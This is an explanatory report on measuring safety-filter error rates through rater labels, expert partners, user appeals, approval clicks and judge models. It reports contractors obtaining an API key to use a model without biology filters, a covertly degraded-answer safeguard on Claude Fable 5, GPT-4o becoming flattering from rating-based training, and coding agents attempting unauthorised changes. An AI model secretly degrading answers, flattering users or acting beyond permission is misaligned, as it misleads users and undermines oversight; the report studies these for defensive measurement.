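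A filter that has stopped working can also have a low miss rate. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's filter with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. The new model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if its filter gives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false positives rose from 23 to 134.

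The miss rate also doesn't measure how often an agent attempts an unauthorised action. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks ended with an unauthorised change, compared with 54 of Codex's, mainly because Claude Code's agent attempted far fewer. When the agents started again with the rules in their instructions, none attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs, so a miss rate can't be calculated for those runs.

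## Getting labels from vendors, partner organisations and experts

These error rates depend on who labelled the test items and what they knew. Developers often buy labels from a vendor, a company that hires and manages raters. For subjects where ordinary raters can't recognise harm, such as nuclear weapons or psychosis, developers need help from government agencies or clinicians.

### The steps of a labelling contract

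Two papers from 2022 describe their labelling in unusual detail. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built a filter for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built to stop a language model from continuing stories in ways that injured characters.

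A contract starts with written instructions. Redwood told its labellers to count a sentence as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Injuries had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. A separate document covered edge cases. Redwood needed this much detail even though it had chosen injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. OpenAI found that vague instructions made raters fall back on their own judgement, and that the inconsistent labels then hindered its model's training. Splitting categories helped, for example separating hateful content that calls for violence from derogatory stereotypes. Misunderstandings are easiest to fix at this stage, because revising instructions takes staff time but no labels.

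Next the vendor or developer selects and trains raters. Redwood used more than 100 people, many of them from the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Surge, but 25 people produced over 95% of the labels. To qualify, raters had to match the answers of Redwood's staff on all ten snippets in an entry test. A rater who errs 30% of the time passes such a test only 3% of the time, so it keeps out people who have misunderstood the rules. It is much worse at detecting carelessness, because a rater who errs 10% of the time passes 35% of the time, while a good rater who errs 2% of the time fails 18% of the time.

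Vendors can also mix test items with known answers into the normal work, to catch raters who become tired or careless later. Measuring one rater's error rate this way takes many items. If a rater gets 5 of 50 wrong, the true error rate could be from 4% to 21%. Staff have to keep writing new items, because raters start to recognise the old ones. Staff also tend to pick items with clear answers, so raters probably do better on them than on borderline text.

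Double labelling, where two raters label the same output, usually costs the most. Suppose a vendor labels 10,000 outputs, 200 of them harmful, and each rater overlooks 10% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If the raters' mistakes are independent, and an adjudicator who settles their disagreements is always right, the options compare like this:

| Procedure | Labels and rulings | Harmful outputs labelled harmless | Harmless outputs labelled harmful |
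|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10,000 | 20 | 49 |
| Second rater on flagged outputs only | 10,296 | 20 | 0 |
| Second rater on everything | 20,134 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority of three raters | 30,000 | 6 | 1 |

Checking only the flagged outputs adds 3% to the cost and removes the incorrect flags, but it finds none of the 20 overlooked outputs because they were never flagged. Real raters tend to mislabel the same difficult outputs, so double labelling will leave more errors than the table shows.

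Redwood double-labelled its whole test set of 100,033 snippets and sent disagreements to a more trusted auditor. It labelled 89% of training snippets only once. Raters disagreed on 391 test snippets, which is 0.391% of the test set but large relative to the 2,447 snippets that were injurious. When one rater marked a snippet as injurious, the other agreed 91% to 93% of the time, depending on how the auditor settled the disagreements. On stories that people had rewritten to fool the classifier, raters disagreed 10.2% of the time.

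This was a problem because each version of Redwood's classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets. If half of the 391 disagreements arose because one rater overlooked an injury, then each rater overlooked about 4% of injuries, and both would have overlooked the same four or so. So the test set may contain more unnoticed injuries than recorded misses. The recorded misses were doubtful too. Redwood's researchers reread the four snippets that at least one version of the classifier had missed, and considered only one clearly injurious.

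Adjudication rules can also shift the boundary of what counts as harmful. In Redwood's training data, a staff member's label overrode the contractors' labels. If there was no staff label, Redwood used the most common label and settled ties in favour of the more injurious option. Raters could answer "Unsure", which Redwood treated as injurious so that the classifier would be cautious. Because of a miscommunication with the vendor, raters did not have that option for the test set. Redwood then dropped it from the adversarial test set for consistency, and raters marked many borderline rewrites "Yes". A trial batch of a hundred snippets would probably have revealed the missing option.

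Auditors can check labels after raters have assigned them. OpenAI found that auditing a random sample didn't work well because so few of the items were harmful. For each of its eight categories, auditors therefore checked 10 items that raters had labelled as harmful, to find wrong flags, and 10 that the current filter scored above 50%, to find harmful text that raters had missed. An audit of 160 items takes little work but is imprecise. If 2 of the 10 flagged items turn out to be harmless, the true share of correct flags could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The audit can still reveal a category that raters have badly misunderstood, but it can't find harmful text that both the raters and the filter missed.

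OpenAI also searched for wrong labels by splitting its training data in half, training a model on each half and having each model score the half it wasn't trained on. Auditors checked a sample of the labels that the models disagreed with. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, raters relabelled every disputed item. Suppose the models dispute 1,000 labels and auditors check 100 of them. If the auditors find 35 errors, raters redo all 1,000, but if they find 25, about 225 other wrong labels probably stay in the data. The method also can't catch mistakes that raters make consistently, because both models learn them. Using it on test sets is risky because it removes label errors that count against the filter but keeps those that the filter shares.

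Raters' questions and disagreements also reveal gaps in the rules. OpenAI held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on items where raters and its own auditors disagreed, then used the feedback to add examples and clearer definitions to the instructions. But each change can make old labels wrong. If a rule changes after raters have labelled 6,000 of 10,000 outputs, someone has to find and relabel the affected ones. This is easier if the developer stores the version of the rules with each label.

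### From labelling examples to reviewing rules

Redwood used about 290,000 human-labelled snippets to train and tune its classifiers. Some developers now train filters with far fewer human labels. Experts commented on the new rules for Anthropic's biology filter in 2026, and Anthropic then created new training data from those rules and retrained the filter. Specialised models can also do some of the labelling. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small language model for labelling content.

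With this approach, a developer can change a rule without paying raters to relabel everything. But a mistake in the rules can spoil every example generated from them, not just one label as a rater's mistake would. Expert comments on the rules also don't provide an error rate for either the experts or the filter. Somebody still has to label a test set to measure those rates, and the quality checks from 2022 remain useful for that labelling.

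### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Many of the people who know which nuclear details are dangerous work for governments and can't discuss them freely. Anthropic therefore developed its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

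Anthropic and NNSA used synthetic prompts rather than labelling real traffic together, because NNSA couldn't share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of these prompts, some harmful and some harmless, using examples from NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier in response to NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

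In this test, the classifier had a recall of 94.8% and no false positives. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 of them harmful, the interval for recall is about 91% to 97%.

A bigger uncertainty is how well the prompts represent real misuse. NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and the test, so the result mostly shows that the classifier learned what NNSA could share. It can't reveal dangers the agency left off the list, perhaps because they were classified. The repeated refinement may also have raised the score, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it used new prompts for the final test.

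Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic, where it did produce false positives. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic recognised them as harmless with a tool that summarises many flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running. These detections show that the classifier worked in the live system, but they are weak evidence of how often it misses subtler prompts, because red teamers write deliberately alarming ones. Anthropic published no error rates for real traffic.

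The real conversations also lacked the expert labels that made the synthetic test valuable. Anthropic's staff decided which flagged conversations were harmless. That is easy for discussion of the news but harder for a technical question about reactor fuel. One solution would be to rewrite flagged conversations without users' details and have NNSA label those.

Some partners advise on what a filter should look for without labelling anything. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) names Deloitte and SecureBio among the organisations the company consulted about how someone might use a model to obtain weapons.

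### How often clinicians agree

Experts may disagree even when they can see everything they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes help from more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers or gave general advice, so not all were raters. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's responses in conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. They were judging the model, but a filter for harmful responses would need the same kind of labels.

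The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. A filter as good as a second clinician would therefore appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time. OpenAI doesn't say what share of responses the clinicians considered undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if that share was half, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if it was a fifth.

If all the disagreements were slips, each clinician would be wrong 13% to 18% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong 5% to 8% of the time. But the clinicians probably also disagree about what a good answer is, such as how firmly it should contradict a delusion, and adding more clinicians wouldn't resolve that. The conversations were chosen to be challenging, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

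Clinicians' time limits how much traffic they can label. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so in practice a faster method has to select the messages that clinicians read. Clinicians can't label the cases this method misses.

### Raters who use language models or lack the background

Developers who pay for human labels may receive labels produced by a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Developers can't detect model use in yes-or-no labels by looking for a model's style, as they sometimes can in written text.

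Double labelling doesn't work if raters secretly use the same language model to choose their labels. Two raters who each err 10% of the time, independently, are both wrong 1% of the time. If they both copy the answers of a model that errs 10% of the time, they are both wrong 10% of the time and may never disagree. Unusually high agreement is therefore a reason to investigate. If the filter is built on a similar model, many of its mistakes will match those in the labels, and its measured error rates will be too low. Raters who paste text into a model may also be sending users' conversations to another company.

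To find out whether labels came from a model, developers can require vendors to disclose any use of models, ask raters for short reasons and include test items that popular models get wrong. None of these measures is conclusive. For example, a model can write the reasons too. Disclosed use is less of a problem, because a developer who knows which labels came from a model can check that model's errors.

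Human raters may also lack the language or background to recognise harm. Only about 5% of the examples in OpenAI's 2022 training set were in languages other than English, and the company had not yet rigorously tested the filter on those languages. If a test set of 10,000 outputs had the same language mix and 1% of the outputs in each language were harmful, it would contain only about five harmful outputs outside English. Raters who know a language only from school may miss its slang and insults, and two such raters will often miss the same ones. Entry tests and audits should therefore cover each language separately.

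Fluency in a language isn't always enough to label text reliably. Markov and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which the researchers, amateur raters and expert raters agreed only 14% of the time, mostly because the researchers saw hate speech where the others didn't.

### Harm to raters

In January 2023 TIME magazine reported on workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. They were entitled to see counsellors, but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive. IBM's *Human exploitation risk for AI* (2025) lists inadequate pay, working conditions and health care, including mental health care, among the risks of building AI models.

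Markov and colleagues describe better protections for OpenAI's raters. Counsellors vetted the raters before they agreed to the work, and the raters learned about its risks in advance. They could use mental-health services or opt out at any time. But developers often know little about what happens inside a vendor. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't say how much Redwood's raters earned, because a third party had handled the labelling. A contract can require the vendor to report pay and let the developer interview raters without their managers present.

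Sampling methods that find more harmful text also expose raters to more of it. When OpenAI selected items that its filter found suspicious or uncertain, along with some random ones, about 40% of the selection was harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of a purely random sample. A rater who reads 200 items a day would see about 80 harmful ones instead of 7. Double labelling exposes a second person to the same harmful items. Developers can reduce the harm to raters by limiting daily exposure and by using models to label blatant cases, so that people read only the uncertain cases.

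Poor working conditions probably make the labels worse as well. TIME reported that the Kenyan workers had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, although Sama put the number at 70. At 250, a worker has about two minutes per passage. If the people most upset by the material leave, those who remain may also be less inclined to label a passage harmful.

### The contractor traffic that Anthropic didn't measure

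Raters sometimes need to see outputs that a filter would block, so it can be reasonable to turn off blocking for them. Anthropic's exemption went much further. According to The Next Web's account of its August 2026 risk report, the company's biology filters didn't run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate prepared answers. Together they produced 133 million exchanges.

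The exemption also disabled logging, so Anthropic had no flag rate, false-positive rate or miss rate for this traffic. If the exemption had turned off only the blocking, the filter would have run as a large shadow deployment. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it would have recorded about 66,500 flags for reviewers to sample.

Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red teamer. Yet in its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic had described manually vetting users exempt from the filters, including checking their organisations and information security, and had judged misuse of those exemptions unlikely. Its first risk report, in February 2026, didn't cover the human-feedback platforms.

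To find out what had happened, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period to flag harmful biological content. The model rated 440 transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams as high risk, of which 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other work. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

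The evidence is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Staff found no misuse in the 30 they read, but the rate could still be about 10%, or around 35 of the 348 they didn't read. A malicious contractor would also have been hardest to spot here, since red teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. The review may have missed other cases because the model searched only people's messages, and an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. The Next Web mentions no check of the transcripts that the model didn't flag, so the review's miss rate is unknown.

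In a separate incident, a few contractors at labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without being blocked by the biology filters. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that someone who claims to have got around the filters may well have found a route where the filters don't run, rather than a prompt they fail to detect. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't cover those routes. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. Developers can look for such gaps by regularly sending known harmful test messages through every route to the model, including the vendors' labelling tools, and checking that the flags appear in the logs.

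## Using reports, appeals and approvals from users

Users see far more of a filter's verdicts than paid raters do, and they label some of them for free. They also know things that raters can only guess at, such as what a request was for and whether they had permission. But users choose when to comment, and those the filter wrongly blocked do so at different rates from those it rightly blocked. Ignoring this difference can make an estimated error rate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

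### What each kind of feedback can reveal

| Feedback | Mistake it can reveal | Who usually stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating of an answer | miss | people who liked the harmful answer |
| Report of a harmful output | miss | people who wanted the harmful output |
| Complaint about a block | false positive | people who reword the request, give up or don't know about the block |
| Appeal | false positive | the same people, and anyone who finds appealing too slow |
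| Refusal of an agent's action | miss, if the filter would have allowed it | people who approve without reading |

User reports reveal misses only when somebody objects to the harmful output. They work best for filters that protect the user, for example from insults, encouragement of self-harm or an agent that deletes the wrong files. They are nearly useless for filters against deliberate misuse, because someone who wanted malware won't report getting it. A developer who receives no reports about bioweapons has learned almost nothing about how often the biology filter misses.

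User reports are more useful to social media platforms than to chatbot providers, because other people see a harmful post and can report it, while the only reader of a private chatbot conversation is usually the person who asked. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), people in the EU complained 1.94 million times in the first half of 2025 that Meta had left up a post they had reported, and Meta then removed about 190,000 of those posts.

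Ratings are plentiful but hard to interpret, since a thumbs-down could mean the answer was harmful, wrong or just too long. A thumbs-up isn't evidence that the answer was safe. In 2025 OpenAI used ratings as an extra training signal for an update to its GPT-4o model, and later said the ratings had probably helped make the model flatter its users.

### Filters that users can't see

Users can't complain about a block they don't know about. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised to tell users whenever its cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation filters sent a request to a weaker model. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety, described another safeguard that users would not see. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back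 covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers worse.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A user flagged by mistake would have seen a poor answer and presumably blamed the model, so a bad rating would have reached Anthropic as a complaint about the model rather than a report of a false positive. The protests began within hours of the launch and were about the paragraph in the system card, not about weakened answers that users had noticed.

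Anthropic apologised for using a hidden safeguard and made it visible. In its explanation, reported in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by attackers. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and ship it quickly "with very few false positives", but it said that this had been the wrong trade-off.

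Anthropic may be right about the false positives, but it gave no number, and users had no way to contradict it. It also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the filters. Comparing complaints before and after the change can't show whether the filter got worse, because complaints would probably have risen anyway once people could see the blocks.

Even with visible filters, small design choices affect how many people complain. Anthropic now shows a notice when Fable switches models and asks users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button. Most flagged users still get an answer from the weaker model, so they have less reason to report the block. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation, which is more annoying. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology filter stops before any output, but not for those that its cybersecurity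 filter stops at that point, so the two filters could get quite different numbers of complaints even with the same error rate.

Users can also be wrong about what triggered the filter, because it checks more than their messages. A user may truthfully complain that a request was innocent when malicious code in an attached file triggered the filter.

### What an overturn rate measures

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It looks like an error rate, but it depends heavily on who appeals.

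Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrongly. Users appeal 5% of the wrong blocks and 1% of the correct ones, which makes 10 and 8 appeals respectively. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they overturn 10 of the 18, or 56%. Those 10 are 1% of all blocks. Neither percentage is close to the true share of wrong blocks, which is 20%.

With w for the share of blocks that are wrong, o for the overturn rate, and a and b for the appeal rates of wrongly and rightly blocked users:

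w ÷ (1 − w) = (o ÷ (1 − o)) × (b ÷ a)

The same overturn rate of 56% is compatible with very different filters:

| How likely wrongly blocked users are to appeal, compared with rightly blocked ones | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 times as likely | 2.4% |
| 5 times as likely | 20% |
| Equally likely | 56% |
| Half as likely | 71% |

The last row is plausible because ordinary users may reword the request instead of appealing, while someone trying to get malware has a strong reason to persist. Without knowing the two appeal rates, the developer can conclude only that at least 10 of the 1,000 blocks were wrong and at least 8 were right. Reviewing 100 blocks chosen at random would be far more informative. If 20 of them were wrong, the interval for the share of wrong blocks would run from 13% to 29%.

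Meta's figures for Facebook posts in the EU show how much users' willingness to appeal can vary. The figures cover the first half of 2025, although some of the complaints are about earlier removals.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints ÷ removals | Complaints that succeeded | Restored ÷ removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
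| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Adult nudity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| All, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta restored the same share of the posts it removed for cybersecurity and for hate speech. But the overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, makes its cybersecurity removals look very poor and its hate speech removals look quite good. People whose posts Meta removed for hate speech appealed about eight times as often, and usually lost.

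Meta also measures wrong removals directly, by having reviewers label a sample of removed content. Some items get two reviewers, with a third to break ties (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts precision at over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so less than a tenth of Facebook's removals were wrong. The 35% overturn rate is far above that, and the 3.3% of removals that Meta restored after complaints is probably well below it, much as in the invented example. The comparison is rough because the precision figures are global and come from a later period.

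In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy compares the problem to crime statistics, which leave out crimes that nobody reports. Criminologists have to survey the public to find these crimes, but a platform holds all of its own content and can sample it.

Appeals are better at revealing a sudden change. Davy describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts. The volume of appeals alone would not have revealed this. Volume also falls whenever a filter blocks less. For example, complaints about Anthropic's biology filter would have dropped after the August 2026 retraining even if the same share of the remaining blocks was wrong.

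Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automatic removals that it later reverses. Across 24 languages, the rate for Facebook posts ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta's tools may be much worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may be more willing to complain. The overall rate for Facebook and Instagram is 4.1%, lower than for any of these languages, presumably because it covers a wider range of content. Meta calls the measure approximate, since some errors never lead to a restored post and some restored posts weren't errors.

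### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions, and it has produced the largest public collection of appeal data. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in about two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of 45 million complaints. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. These rates can't be used to compare the accuracy of the two platforms' moderation, because a shop's sellers and a video site's uploaders complain about different things and for different reasons.

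Users who lose can go to an outside body. Maynard reports that 85.5% of those decisions went against the platform and asks whether stronger cases survive to that stage or platforms are too easy on themselves. There is a duller explanation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results of about 10,300 decisions that this independent body made between April 2025 and March 2026:

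| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

The centre overturned 59% of the cases it reviewed, or 88% if default decisions are included. Maynard's 85.5% probably includes many default decisions. The centre makes these when a platform doesn't send the content, so they aren't evidence of whether the platform had judged it correctly.

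The overturn rate also depends on who reviews the appeal. When people appealed Facebook's decision to leave up a post they had reported, Meta reversed the decision about 10% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of the decisions to leave content up that it reviewed, most of them about hate speech. The centre saw a small and unusual selection of cases from several platforms, so the difference between the rates doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's own reviewers were wrong. But a developer who reviews appeals against its own filter should expect an outside reviewer to get a different overturn rate.

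AI companies publish much less. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features that fall under the law. The company's main appeal figures are about banned accounts, not blocked answers. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. The company therefore reversed 10.6% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones instead of appealing.

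The overturn rate was about 3% in both halves of 2025. Anthropic granted about 1,000 of 35,000 appeals in the first half (Anthropic, 2025) and 1,700 of 52,000 in the second. The later rise to 10.6% could mean more wrongful bans, more generous reviewers or a change in who appeals. The 10.6% may be too low, because some appeals may still have been waiting for a decision, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* warns that replies can be slow.

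The percentages from social media don't carry over to safety filters. A removed post may have taken hours to make and may earn its author money, so an appeal is often worth the trouble. A user whose chatbot request is blocked can reword it in ten seconds, so appeals against a filter would probably be rarer and come from more determined people, only some of whom would be harmless professionals. The overturn rate would still differ from the error rate, as it does wherever people choose whether to appeal.

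### Approval clicks in Claude Code

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the user's answers are another kind of label. Anthropic's August 2026 study of its Claude Code agent suggests that treating each approval as a "harmless" label and each refusal as a "harmful" one would work badly.

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was an evaluation, without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the testers and the filter disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

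| | Filter blocked it | Filter allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a developer didn't know which commands were dangerous and used the 143 that people refused as its harmful test set. The filter blocked 137 of them, so its miss rate would appear to be 4% when it was actually 11%, because people and the filter both tend to catch the obvious cases. For the same reason, capture-recapture would give an estimate of 937 × 143 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, which is 75 too few.

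In real use, users would also refuse many harmless commands that they just didn't want. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If 1% of the agent's proposed actions were dangerous and users refused 13.6% of those, about 4.5% of refused actions would be dangerous. About 0.9% of approved actions would be dangerous, only slightly below the 1% rate for all proposed actions.

Testers also paid less attention as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group, but either way a late approval is even weaker evidence that a command is safe than an early one. Many actions are never put to users for approval, because a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Users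 are more careful with some other questions, and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, though probably more often because they want something else than because the plan is dangerous.

Anthropic makes the filter, ran the study and used the result to justify turning the filter on by default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them more careless than real users, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The filter caught 89% of plainly dangerous commands, but in tests of subtler ones it missed between 17% and 81%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constantly being asked to approve actions wears people out, but points out that the filter still let 11% through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from planted instructions.

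Approval clicks are still too unreliable to use as labels. Even if real users were three times as attentive as the testers, they would approve about 59% of clearly dangerous commands.

### Careless and hostile feedback

Some users give wrong feedback on purpose. Someone whose harmful request was rightly blocked has a reason to claim it was harmless. A developer who retrained the filter on such complaints without checking them would let attackers loosen it.

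Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022 so that it could learn from conversations. In related work, Meta researchers Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared ways of training on feedback from a mixture of helpful users and trolls in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Methods that looked for trolls using all of a user's contributions worked better than methods that judged each contribution separately.

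A developer can screen out trolls by comparing users' labels with reliable labels it already has. Suppose a helpful user mislabels 10% of outputs and a troll mislabels 80%. A single label is weak evidence of which kind of user gave it. But if each user has labelled ten outputs for which the developer has reliable labels, ignoring anyone with five or more wrong would exclude only 0.2% of helpful users and let through only 0.6% of trolls. A patient attacker could evade this check by labelling honestly on every subject except one, such as malware, so the developer should check users' records separately for each subject.

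Platforms sometimes suspend users for bad complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. Only 438 suspensions were for unfounded reports of other people's content. Suspensions may deter bad complaints, but they probably also deter some users with good ones, and they change the overturn rate without changing the filter.

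### Making user feedback usable

**Random follow-up questions** give users less control over which blocks are reviewed. In the example with 1,000 blocks, 200 of them wrong, suppose the developer picks 300 blocks at random and asks each user what the request was for. The sample contains about 60 wrong blocks. If half of the wrongly blocked users reply and a quarter of the others do, there are about 90 replies. Reviewers reading those exchanges would find that 33% of the blocks were wrong. That is still above the true rate of 20%, but much closer to it than the 56% from appeals.

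The developer also knows who didn't reply, and can correct for the missing replies. If reviewers read 70 of the 210 exchanges without replies, they should find about 10 wrong blocks, which scales up to 30 for all 210. Adding the 30 wrong blocks among the replies gives 60 out of 300, or 20%. Users can supply facts that reviewers couldn't get from reading a random sample on their own, such as a contract for a security test, but reviewers still have to check those claims where they can.

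The same questions are much less useful for measuring misses. If there are 10 misses in a million exchanges, almost everyone questioned will have seen nothing harmful, and users who asked for something harmful have a strong reason to lie.

**Trusted reporters** are people or organisations whose reports a developer has grounds to take seriously. Under the Digital Services Act, national authorities appoint "trusted flaggers" to report illegal content. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took action on 79% of 401 reports from trusted flaggers, compared with about 19% of 654,000 reports from ordinary users. The 79% figure excludes another 339 trusted flagger reports that Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action. If all 339 concerned Facebook, the rate would be 43%. The two groups also report different things, and well over half of the trusted flaggers' reports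 were about fraud.

For a safety filter, the equivalent might be security professionals or biologists whose identity the developer has verified. Their complaints come with some evidence of who is asking and why, which reviewers otherwise lack. But these users are a small group who do unusual work, so their complaints can show that a filter blocks a legitimate task but not how often it does so for everyone else.

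Having experts review only a sample of complaints keeps the work manageable. If 5,000 people complain in a month, experts can read 200 complaints at random and estimate how many of the total are justified. That estimate applies only to complaints, so the review is mainly useful for showing which topics to investigate. If 40 of the 200 are about school biology, the developer can draw a random sample of blocked biology questions and measure how many are harmless.

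After launching an automated tool, Meta watches how often it acts, how many people appeal and how many appeals succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may send a sample of the tool's recent decisions to human reviewers, or switch the tool off if it is clearly broken. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled false positives for a brief period in late 2025. A monthly random sample could easily miss a fault that lasts a day, but a jump in successful appeals might expose it within hours, since Meta's median time to decide a complaint is under an hour.

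## Using models as labellers and correcting for wrong labels

Measuring a rare mistake can take far more labels than users or paid raters can usually supply, so developers often use judge models to label outputs. These models also make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort a filter's measured recall. Several statistical methods can correct for this, but most still need some human labels.

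### Why developers use judge models

A judge only has to label a sample of outputs, so a developer can use a much larger model than it could afford to run on all traffic, and can give it the whole conversation and a long policy. General-purpose models also label fairly well. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that asking one whether a question was harmful worked much better than specialised commercial products, some of which caught almost nothing when a harmful question was asked directly or in an unfamiliar encoding. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a typical arrangement for safety evaluations, in which Anthropic's models grade Claude's responses and people check the grades.

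### Checking a judge against people

The usual way to check a judge is to have people label a sample and then fill in the two-by-two table, with the judge in place of the filter. The sample needs items that a poor judge would get wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, for example, pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one context that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. About 21 crowd workers labelled each of the 900 items. A judge that ignored the context would give both versions of a query the same label, so it would be right only about half the time.

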